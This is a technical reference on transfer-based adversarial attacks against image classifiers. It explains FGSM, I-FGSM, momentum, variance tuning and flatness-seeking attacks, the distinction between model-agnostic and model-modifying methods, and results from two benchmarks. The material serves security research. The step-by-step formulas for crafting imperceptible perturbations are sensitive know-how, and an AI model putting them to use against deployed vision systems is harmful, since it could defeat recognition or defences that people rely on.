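# Model-agnostic and model-modifying methods for transferable adversarial attacks

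## What a transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is typically too small for a person to notice. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the alteration on their own network, the surrogate model, and submits the altered image to a different network, the target model, whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Transferability is the degree to which images made on the surrogate also fool targets.

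*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred methods for raising the transfer success rate. Many are model-agnostic, meaning they leave the surrogate alone and change only how the attacker optimises the image. Many others are model-modifying, meaning they change the surrogate's internal computation or its weights. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds comes from image classifiers.

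*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported that a tiny perturbation tuned to fool one network can also fool others. In one of its tests on handwritten digits, perturbations made for one small network caused a second, smaller network to misclassify 20.3% of the images. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors in the second network.

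### What the attacker has and lacks

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual threat model. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, including its architecture, parameters and gradients, but no access to the target's parameters or gradients. The attacker also does not query the target while making the image, which distinguishes transfer attacks from query-based attacks, where the attacker uses the target's outputs to adjust the image.

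The attacker usually knows what data the target was trained on. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the target, not even how it resizes and crops incoming images. In practice, both the attacker's network and the target are trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Knowing the training data is a fairly generous assumption, and success rates measured under it may not carry over to a system trained on private data.

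An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder. The figures below are for untargeted attacks unless marked as targeted.

### One step or many

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the surrogate and L for the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate puts less probability on the correct label. The attacker looks for an image x′ that solves

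maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each one change by at most 16 levels. The attacker wants to maximise the target's loss but cannot compute it, so they maximise the surrogate's loss instead.

The simplest solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes three operations:

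1. Run the image through the surrogate and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

As a formula, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The sign comes from treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels. Each pixel then contributes its slope times its movement, so the loss increases most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however shallow its slope. The total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum grows with the number of pixel values while ε stays fixed, and a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the output.

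Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that near-linear behaviour is why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer. This explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports exact counts of the linear pieces that a network's output passes through along a line from an image, with significantly more in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. FGSM still works, but the slopes measured at the original image become less accurate as the image changes.

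The iterative version, I-FGSM, deals with this by taking small steps and measuring the slopes afresh each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))),

where x₀ is the original image, α is the step size and Clip pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit.

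In an invented example, an image has three pixel values, (120, 200, 64), the budget is 8 levels, and the slopes of the loss are (0.03, −0.01, 0.002). The signs of the slopes are (+, −, +), so FGSM returns (128, 192, 72). The linear estimate of the increase in loss is 8 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.002) = 0.336. The third pixel changes as much as the first, although its slope is one-fifteenth as steep.

I-FGSM with a step of 2 levels first moves to (122, 198, 66). If the slopes there are (0.02, −0.02, −0.004), the third has changed sign, so the next step gives (124, 196, 64). This returns the third pixel to its starting value, whereas FGSM moved it by 8 levels. If the first pixel later reaches 128 and its slope is still positive, the next step takes it to 130 and the clip brings it back to 128.

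FGSM costs one gradient evaluation, meaning one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. I-FGSM costs one per step.

### Why the stronger attack can transfer worse

I-FGSM fools the surrogate far more often than FGSM does, but it is often the less successful attack on other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues made images with both attacks, using a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%. Against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, I-FGSM succeeded 36.5% of the time and FGSM 54.6%. Against ViT, a vision transformer, the rates were 7.5% for I-FGSM and 11.9% for FGSM.

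The standard explanation is overfitting, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) state most clearly in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They compare making an adversarial image to training a model. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate corresponds to the training data, and transfer to an unseen target corresponds to generalisation. FGSM underfits because it relies on one linear approximation across the whole budget. I-FGSM overfits because it climbs greedily to the nearest peak of the surrogate's loss. Networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small regions of error that the others lack, and a greedy climb easily ends in one of those.

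They tested this by varying the number of steps from 1 to 10 on an Inception v3 surrogate. Success against three other networks gradually fell as the steps increased. After ten steps, I-FGSM fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. The pattern did not hold in all their results. With Inception v4 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, I-FGSM did slightly better than FGSM, 35.8% to 32.7%. To counter the decline, they added momentum, which carries past gradients forward from step to step.

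The measured gap in transfer between single-step and iterative attacks also depends on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training examples. When they counted only images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, FGSM transferred 56% of the time, I-FGSM 46%, and an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class 13%. When they counted every image the attack produced, the figures were 52%, 51% and 32%.

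So the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM nearly disappears. The first measure excludes images on which FGSM failed against its own surrogate, which happens often. The second measure is also flawed because it includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. An ordinary Inception v3 in the same paper misclassified about 22% of clean images, so such errors probably account for much of the 32%.

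Some theory also supports the overfitting explanation. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) shows that a perturbation built from many small steps leans more towards the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most sharply than a single step of the same total length does. Sharp curvature is plausibly specific to one network, though that is an interpretation and not part of the proof. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) still describes badly coordinated attacks as collapsing into white-box attacks that overfit the surrogate's artefacts.

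### The parts of a network that shape the gradient

Every attack above needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and backpropagation computes it. A network is a chain of layers. The forward pass computes each layer's output from the one before: z₁ from the image x, z₂ from z₁, and so on up to zₙ and the loss. The backward pass then multiplies the layers' derivatives together:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂zₙ · ∂zₙ/∂zₙ₋₁ · … · ∂z₂/∂z₁ · ∂z₁/∂x.

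In a real network, each factor is a matrix or a vector, but the gradient is still a product, so changing one factor changes all of the gradient signal that reaches the pixels through it. An attacker who has the surrogate can also replace a factor in the backward pass without changing the forward pass, and therefore without changing the network's predictions.

The most common non-linear component in convolutional networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its derivative is therefore 1 or 0, so a unit with an input of −0.01 passes back no gradient, even though a tiny change to the image might activate it. Max-pooling also blocks some gradients. It shrinks a grid of values by keeping only the largest in each small window. In a two-by-two window, the position of the largest value receives the whole gradient and the other three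 receive none.

A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it: zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + r(zᵢ). The first term is the skip connection and the second is the residual branch. The derivative is 1 + r′, so two blocks in a row give

(1 + r₁′)(1 + r₂′) = 1 + r₁′ + r₂′ + r₁′r₂′.

Each term is one route for the gradient. The 1 is the route through only the skip connections, and the last term is the route through both residual branches. ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks and so 2¹⁶ routes, and an attacker can weight some more heavily than others.

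Vision transformers cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a vector called a token. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares each token's query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The gradient can therefore flow back through both the values and the weights. Transformers also have skip connections around their attention layers, so the expansion above applies to them too.

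### Two benchmarks and their protocols

Most of the comparable evidence on transfer methods comes from TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The two benchmarks differ in nearly every setting.

| | 2026 benchmark | TA-Bench (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000, from an ImageNet-compatible set | 5,000, all classified correctly by every main target |
| Budget ε | 16/255 | 8/255 |
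| Steps | 10, of 1.6/255 each | 100, of 1/255 each |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 by default | ten networks in turn |
| Targets | eight ordinary networks and five defences | the other nine of the ten, plus fifteen more in a further test |
| Result reported | success rate (higher means a stronger attack) | target accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) |

The eight ordinary networks in the 2026 benchmark are four convolutional networks, including the surrogate ResNet-50, and four vision transformers. The defences are a network trained on adversarial images, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and three systems that try to clean the image first (HGD, NRP and DiffPure). The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target labels wrongly. Ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to 16/255, so a pixel reaches its limit only if every step pushes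 it in the same direction. In TA-Bench, a pixel can reach its limit in eight steps, which leaves 92 steps to rearrange the perturbation within the budget.

Li and colleagues report the targets' accuracy because a fair success rate requires images that every target classifies correctly, and that set changes whenever someone adds a target. They average accuracy over the targets for each surrogate, and then often over the surrogates. They also apply each target's own resizing and cropping to the images, a step many earlier papers skipped. For I-FGSM images made with ResNet-50, this step raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so skipping it makes attacks look slightly stronger than they are.

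Including transformers among the targets matters more. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, found that tests confined to convolutional networks, which share architectural biases, often overestimate transferability. They also found that the ranking of attacks changed when they widened the set of targets.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an untargeted attack at 16/255, the larger budget used in the 2026 benchmark, can succeed just by degrading the image, without finding any weakness that the two networks share. They prefer 4/255 and count only images that every system under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. The success-rate formula in the 2026 benchmark has no such filter. Against the benchmark's adversarially trained network, FGSM scores 40.0% and I-FGSM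 39.7%, although their scores differ widely elsewhere. Such similar scores would be expected if the network already misclassified most of those images before the attack.

For these reasons, the two benchmarks' numbers cannot be compared directly, even after subtracting accuracy from 100. I-FGSM from ResNet-50 leaves TA-Bench's targets at 87.79% accuracy, which is a success rate of about 12%. The 2026 benchmark reports an average success rate of 27.7% for the same attack from the same architecture. This average includes the ResNet-50 surrogate itself, at 99.6%, and falls to about 21.7% without it. The remaining difference could come from the doubled budget, the number of steps, the choice of targets or the images that the targets misclassify even without an attack, but these effects cannot be separated using the published figures.

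## How to tell the two kinds of method apart

Published classifications of transfer methods disagree about which ones leave the surrogate unchanged, so this reference uses its own test. Suppose the attacker has a function that takes an image and a label and returns the surrogate's loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker can call it on any image, as often as they like, but has no other access to the surrogate. A method is model-agnostic if someone could write it using only this function, and model-modifying if they would need access to the network's internals.

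I-FGSM is model-agnostic because each step calls the gradient function once, at the current image. Momentum is also model-agnostic because it only stores gradients that the function has already returned. Giving extra weight to the skip connections in a ResNet is model-modifying, because the function returns one gradient that already sums the contributions from all the routes through the network, and the attacker has no general way to separate them from outside the model.

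Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating this distinction in print, in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*. They object that momentum and random resizing treat the whole network "as a single component" and ignore its architecture.

### Forward pass, backward pass and weights

A model-modifying attack can change the network's forward pass, its backward pass or its weights. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried all three on a VGG-19 network trained to sort small images into ten classes. They first deleted the ReLUs from its last two blocks, which changed the forward pass and therefore the backward pass. This hurt the network's accuracy, so they fine-tuned it, which changed the weights. Finally, they put the ReLUs back and skipped them only in the backward pass. This version,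 LinBP, keeps the original predictions and needs no fine-tuning.

Changing the forward or backward pass requires the layers' code, and changing the weights usually also requires training data. One exception is Adversarial Weight Tuning, a method in the 2026 benchmark, which adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack using the adversarial images instead of training data.

An attacker who has downloaded a public ImageNet network normally has all of this already. The practical difference is then the work of finding the right layers in each new architecture and deciding what to do with them.

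### Where published classifications put the line

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues sort methods into four groups. They describe one group, input augmentations and optimisers, as generally "architecture-independent". They label another, "gradient computation", as "DNN-specific". This group covers changes to the loss, the forward pass or the backward pass. The other two groups are substitute model training and generative modelling, in which the attacker trains a separate network to produce the perturbations.

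In the 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues sort attacks into six classes: gradient-based, input transformation-based, advanced objective function, generation-based, model-related and ensemble-based. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers whose inner workings are hidden, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) use five. Their "surrogate refinement" class is very broad and includes ensembles, new activation functions, architectural changes and different training strategies.

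| What the attacker does | Working test | TA-Bench | 2026 benchmark | *SoK* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the optimiser | model-agnostic | input augmentation and optimiser | gradient-based | gradient stabilisation |
| Transforms the input | model-agnostic | input augmentation and optimiser | input transformation-based | input augmentation |
| Uses several unchanged surrogates | model-agnostic | no group | ensemble-based | surrogate refinement |
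| Computes the loss at a hidden layer | borderline | gradient computation | advanced objective function | better loss functions |
| Changes the forward or backward pass | model-modifying | gradient computation | mostly model-related | surrogate refinement |
| Changes the weights | model-modifying | substitute model training | model-related or ensemble-based | surrogate refinement |

The table shows where most methods of each type fall, but some methods are classified unexpectedly. Variance tuning (VT) averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the image, and TAIG uses integrated gradients, which are gradients accumulated along a path of images. Both can be written using only the loss-and-gradient function, yet Li and colleagues classify them as DNN-specific. Wang, Ge and colleagues classify VT as gradient-based and TAIG as an advanced objective.

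Li and colleagues' own experiment suggests that VT and TAIG belong with the input augmentations. They compared VT, TAIG and a related method, IR, with plain baselines that used the same augmentations and the same number of backward passes per step. The baselines reduced the targets' accuracy more, so most of the three methods' benefit probably came from augmenting the input and averaging the gradients.

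The 2026 benchmark also separates methods that do nearly the same thing to the network. ILPD and DHF both mix the hidden features of the adversarial image with those of the clean one, but the benchmark lists ILPD as an advanced objective and DHF as model-related. Under the working test, both change the forward pass. The benchmark's ensemble-based class, in contrast, groups methods that change different parts of the process. Ghost Networks changes the forward pass by randomly dropping units and perturbing skip connections inside one surrogate, while LGV changes the weights by training the surrogate further to collect several versions of it.

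### Losses computed at a hidden layer

Feature-level losses are the hardest case for the test. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman et al., 2019) presents the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which uses the output F(x) of one chosen hidden layer.

1. Run an ordinary attack for a few steps to get a first adversarial image x′.
2. Record how far it moved the hidden layer: Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x).
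3. Start again from the original image and look for an x″ within the budget that maximises the dot product (F(x″) − F(x)) · Δ′.

The first attack supplies a direction, and ILA pushes the hidden layer's output further along it. The budget limits how much each pixel can change but doesn't directly limit how far that output moves, so ILA can often do this without exceeding the budget.

Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of the momentum attack with 10 steps followed by 10 of ILA, using a ResNet-18 surrogate on small images. Switching to ILA lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% to 37.7% but raised the ResNet-18's own accuracy from 5.7% to 11.3%, so the images transferred better even though they fooled the surrogate less often.

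FIA and NAA also work at a hidden layer but weight its features by importance. FIA takes the weights from gradients averaged over randomly masked copies of the image. NAA calculates how much each hidden unit contributes to the network's output. Both then suppress the features that matter most to the correct classification.

How much these feature-level losses help depends heavily on the back-end attack, meaning the optimiser and input transformations they run on. With plain I-FGSM as the back-end, Li and colleagues measured an average target accuracy of 91.58% for the baseline, 82.10% for ILA, 80.07% for FIA and 72.65% for NAA, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. With a back-end that combines four input augmentations with a form of momentum, the baseline reached 42.42%. Adding NAA to it gave 42.60%, and adding FIA weakened the attack considerably, to 54.14%.

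In the 2026 benchmark, which runs these losses on top of momentum, the early versions also add little. Momentum alone has an average success rate of 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for ILA, 38.6% for FIA and 40.5% for NAA. BFA, a later feature-level method, reaches 71.6%, so the feature-level approach can work much better than it does in those three.

Feature-level losses fail the working test because they need hidden features, which the loss-and-gradient function does not return. But "model-modifying" is a poor name for them, since every layer still computes its usual output and derivative. *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists ILA under model modification on the grounds that it removes the surrogate's later layers, which is also a fair description of the calculation. It seems best to treat these losses as a borderline group that needs access to the layers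 but does not alter them.

### Several unchanged models

An ensemble attack uses more than one surrogate. Fang and colleagues call this model modification too, but the attacker does not have to look inside any of the networks. If the attack averages the losses of K surrogates, its gradient is the average of their K gradients, and the attacker gets each one from a separate function.

Averaging the probabilities that the surrogates give to the correct label is only slightly harder. With the usual cross-entropy loss, surrogate k gives the correct label a probability of pₖ = exp(−Lₖ). The gradient of the combined loss is then

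(p₁∇L₁ + … + p_K∇L_K) / (p₁ + … + p_K),

which again uses only losses and input gradients. A third version averages the logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. That takes the full output of each network, but still nothing from the hidden layers. Ensembles therefore count as model-agnostic here. What they demand is more networks, which someone has to train or find.

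### Why transforming the input counts as model-agnostic

In one sense, every input transformation changes the model. If the attacker applies a transformation T, such as darkening or resizing, before the image reaches the surrogate f, the attack increases the loss of f(T(x)). This is equivalent to giving the original image to a different network, f∘T, whose first layer is T, and attacking that network.

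In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) call a transformation T "loss-preserving" if the loss on T(x) is about the same as the loss on x, and they call replacing the model f with f∘T "model augmentation". They used darkened copies of the image this way to get something like an ensemble without training more networks.

The transformation still passes the working test because of the chain rule:

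∇ₓL(f(T(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = T(x).

J is the matrix of T's derivatives, which the attacker knows because they chose T. They call the function on the transformed image and multiply the gradient it returns by Jᵀ. For instance, if T halves every pixel value, they call the function on the darkened image and halve the returned gradient. T acts as an extra layer outside the network, so the attacker doesn't need access to the network's internals.

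An ensemble made this way is more limited than one made of separately trained networks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, point out that all its members share one set of weights. The members differ only in the transformation and in how the surrogate's early layers respond to it. Two transformed images can look quite different but produce nearly the same response, and then the second gradient may add little.

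### Why an altered backward pass is different

An attack on f∘T follows the true gradient of a loss, whereas an attack with an altered backward pass may not follow the gradient of any loss. For example, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* notes that the forward and backward passes in LinBP correspond to two different functions.

We can check whether a set of slopes is the gradient of some loss by adding up slope times movement along a path that returns to its starting point. If the slopes are a gradient, the sum along any path equals the change in the loss, so the total for this path must be zero.

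In an invented example with two inputs, a and b, the loss is L = ½(ReLU(a) + b)². When a is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the true gradient is (0, b), but a backward pass that ignores the ReLU returns (b, b). Integrating the true gradient around the square from (−2, 0) to (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and back gives 0, ½, 0 and −½ along the four sides, which adds up to zero. Integrating the altered gradient gives 0, ½, −1 and −½, which adds up to −1, so it is not the gradient of any loss function.

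Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, ran the same check numerically. They studied networks whose units fire all-or-nothing pulses, which are usually trained with a substitute derivative because the real one is useless. In a small test network with smooth units, they replaced the derivative of a steep curve with that of a flatter one and added up the resulting gradient around a closed circle. The total was not zero, even with finer steps. In one case, the altered derivative also had the opposite sign to the true one. The circle was in the space of the network's weights, not its inputs, but the chain rule works the same way for both.

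At any single image, though, an altered backward pass can be rewritten as an altered forward pass. Fang and colleagues do this for methods that shrink the gradient through a residual branch r by a factor γ. They replace the block's output z + r(z) with

z + γ·r(z) + C, where C = (1 − γ)·r(z) is held constant.

The output is the same as before, but the derivative is 1 + γr′ instead of 1 + r′. C is correct only for the current image, so the attacker has to reset it after each step. Each step is therefore gradient ascent on a slightly different function.

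### What the distinction is good for

The clearest practical difference is how many surrogate models a method can run on. Li and colleagues ran their input augmentations and optimisers on all ten TA-Bench surrogates. They ran the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), which favors the gradient through skip connections, on only eight, because VGG-19 and Inception v3 have no skip connections. They ran ConBP, which smooths the derivative of the ReLU, on three, and PNA, which is designed for vision transformers, on four. The feature-level losses, which fall on the border between the two kinds, ran on all ten. A method's limits can change with more work. Wang, Mo and colleagues later extended SGM to Inception networks by using the networks' parallel paths of different lengths.

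The two kinds of method also tend to differ in how much computation they need and when. Many model-agnostic methods need extra gradient evaluations for every image, and VT uses 20 backward passes per step. Among model-modifying methods, SGM adds almost no computation, and in methods that use fine-tuning, the attacker fine-tunes the model only once, before attacking any image.

Whether a method is model-agnostic or model-modifying is a poor guide to how strong the attack is. In the 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success rates range from 27.7% to 91.2% for model-agnostic methods and from 38.2% to 86.4% for the model-related class.

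## Steadying the gradient without touching the model

Some model-agnostic methods change only the update rule, which determines where the attacker measures gradients and how the attacker combines them into a step. All the methods in this section build on I-FGSM. Below, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the surrogate's loss at image x.

### Momentum and look-ahead

MI-FGSM, the momentum attack by Dong and colleagues, keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

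gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Gradient sizes vary from step to step, so the attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, ‖·‖₁, to keep large ones from outweighing the rest. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2, and transfer peaked at around 1. Each step takes one gradient evaluation, as in I-FGSM.

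Suppose one pixel's normalised slopes over three steps are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again, for a net move of one step up. MI-FGSM follows the running totals, which with μ = 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so it moves the pixel up three times.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised success against Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues think that a steadier path carries the image past small regions where only the surrogate is wrong, and they found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They also mention that the gain could come from a larger overall perturbation, since a pixel that keeps moving the same way ends up further from its starting value, though still within ε of it. Size can't fully explain the gain, because FGSM already makes the largest perturbation the budget allows and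 transfers much less well than MI-FGSM.

NI-FGSM, by Lin and colleagues, adds a look-ahead borrowed from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard optimisation method. It measures the gradient at a shifted point

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

and otherwise follows the momentum formulas, with ∇L(x̃ₜ) in place of ∇L(xₜ). The shifted point lies where the accumulated gradients are already pushing the image, so the attacker can correct the direction a step earlier. The cost is still one gradient evaluation per step.

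The gain over momentum is modest and depends on the target. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, measured a rise in success rate from 43.6% to 51.7% for attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, but only from 13.1% to 13.5% against an adversarially trained Inception v3.

Taken literally, the formula makes the look-ahead negligible. The absolute values in a normalised gradient add up to 1 across roughly 150,000 pixel values, so even after nine steps the look-ahead shifts each value by at most about a ten-thousandth of a colour level on average. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum would make the shift comparable to an ordinary step, and the code behind the published gains presumably does this.

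### Variance tuning

Momentum averages gradients along the path of the attack. Wang and He also use gradients from points around the path. They define

V(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇L(x + rᵢ) − ∇L(x),

where each rᵢ shifts every pixel value by its own random amount, up to β · ε in either direction. They call V the gradient variance, but it is a difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the point itself. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, adds it to the current gradient before updating the total:

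gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇L(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇L(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

The correction is computed from the previous step's image. Wang, Ge and colleagues instead write the formula with V(xₜ), so the two copies of ∇L(xₜ) cancel and only the average gradient of the neighbours remains.

Wang and He use 20 neighbours, so each step takes 21 gradient evaluations. Adding more neighbours improves success only slowly. They set β to 1.5, which puts neighbours up to 24 levels away when the budget is 16. With these settings, attacks made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 71.7% of the time, up from 43.6% with momentum alone, and fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 32.8% of the time, up from 13.1%. Much of this gain probably comes from averaging many gradients, as the equal-compute baselines in TA-Bench suggested.

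### Searching for flat maxima

A flat maximum is a high-loss point whose neighbours also have high loss. The idea comes from research on training, where networks that settle in flat regions of low loss tend to generalise better. In an attack, flatness refers to small changes to the image rather than to the network's weights.

An invented example shows why flatness might help. The surrogate's loss has a sharp peak of 10 that falls by 4 for each level a pixel changes, and a flat peak of 8 that falls by 0.5. The target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by two levels. An image at the surrogate's sharp peak then has a loss of 2 on the target, while an image at the flat peak has a loss of 7.

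Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, turn this into an attack called PGN, for Penalizing Gradient Norm. A steep slope near the image means the region is not flat, so they subtract a penalty for steepness and look for the image x′ within the budget that maximises

L(x′) − λ · max ‖∇L(x″)‖₂,

where x″ ranges over the points within a distance ζ of x′, ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

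Finding the steepest neighbour is impractical, so PGN samples a random neighbour z and uses it for both terms. The gradient of the penalty still involves H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is expensive to use. If u is the unit vector in the direction of ∇L(z), the attacker needs ∇L(z) − λ · H · u. PGN estimates H · u from two ordinary gradients a short distance α apart:

H · u ≈ (∇L(z) − ∇L(z − α · u)) / α

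Substituting this and writing δ for λ/α gives

(1 − δ) · ∇L(z) + δ · ∇L(z − α · u).

So the penalty amounts to mixing in the gradient from a point slightly downhill. In the paper's tests, δ worked best at 0.5, which gives a plain average of the two gradients. PGN does this for 20 random neighbours, using 40 gradient evaluations per step, and passes the average to the momentum formula.

The approximation lowers the success rate only slightly. In a test on 1,000 images with I-FGSM, the penalty raised success against Inception v4 from 27.8% to 39.2% with directly computed second derivatives and to 37.9% with the approximation. The approximation cut the running time from 470 seconds to 96.

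An earlier attack, RAP (Reverse Adversarial Perturbation), takes a max-min approach. At each step it looks for the nearby point where the loss is lowest, then changes the image to raise the loss there. MEF (Maximin Expected Flatness), from Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, replaces the lowest single point with the worst neighbourhood. In symbols, their description amounts to

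max over x′ in the budget, min over c near x′, of the average of L(z) for z near c.

The inner average smooths out outliers, and the minimum directs the attack to the weakest area around the image. MEF approximates that minimum by using gradients to guide samples towards low-loss neighbourhoods. It also reuses gradients between the inner and outer stages, which halves the computation. Qiu and colleagues report success rates 4% above PGN's with half the computation, and 8% above with the same amount.

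Qiu and colleagues motivate the combination with a test on 100 images, using adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 to attack Inception v3. After success had levelled off, the similarity between successive gradients was 0.10 to 0.25 for attacks that target the worst nearby point and 0.38 to 0.88 for attacks that average over the neighbourhood. They read the low values as a sign of jumping between sharp peaks and the high values as a sign of settling too early on a mediocre plateau. The similarities fit that reading but don't show that either behaviour reduces transfer.

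### Scores on the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran these attacks under the same protocol, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. The compute listed in the table is for each method's original settings.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per step | Average success | Average without the surrogate | Success against ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 27.7% | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% | 14.5% |
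| NI-FGSM | 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 52.7% | 48.8% | 31.9% |
| PGN | 40 | 70.6% | 68.2% | 50.1% |
| MEF | about 20, or 40 at PGN's budget | 77.5% | 75.7% | 68.4% |

MEF's lead over PGN comes mostly from ordinary networks. Against the adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, PGN does very slightly better.

Newer methods are not reliably stronger. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after VMI-FGSM, 10 have a lower average. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons that leave out strong earlier methods. That is a fair criticism of claims to be the best, but some of the 10 also need much less computation than VMI-FGSM. IE-FGSM, for example, averages the gradients at two points per step and scores 43.1%, which is better than momentum (MI-FGSM). Lower computation does not justify AI-FGTM's score of 36.3%, because its formula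 uses one gradient per step, the same as MI-FGSM.

### Does flatness cause the transfer?

Attacks designed to find flat regions often transfer well, and plots of the surrogate's loss around their images look flatter, but it is less clear that flatness is the reason they transfer. Ge and colleagues tested their assumption by adding the gradient penalty to existing attacks, which raised average success by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. But the penalised attacks also used gradient information from a random neighbour, which the originals lacked. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness to transfer.

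Qiu and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming the connection and offer a proof that making the loss flatter on average around an image reduces the discrepancy between models. This makes it plausible that flatness helps attacks transfer, but a small discrepancy helps the attacker only if the surrogate's loss is already high. The proof also doesn't show how much of the measured improvement comes from flatness.

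The benchmark suggests that sampling many neighbours matters more than the penalty. GNP, an earlier attack, penalises the gradient norm with a similar finite-difference estimate but doesn't sample random neighbours. It scores 43.6%, only 5.3 points above momentum. GRA averages gradients over sampled neighbours without the penalty and scores 67.9%, close to PGN's 70.6%. However, GRA also corrects for pixels whose gradients keep changing sign, so sampling may not account for all of its gain.

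PGN's neighbours can also be fairly far from the current image. Ge and colleagues state their assumption for a small radius, but they set ζ to three times the budget, so a sampled pixel can differ from its current value by 48 levels. Averaging over such noisy images could help because it removes detail that only the surrogate responds to, whether or not the final image sits on a flat peak.

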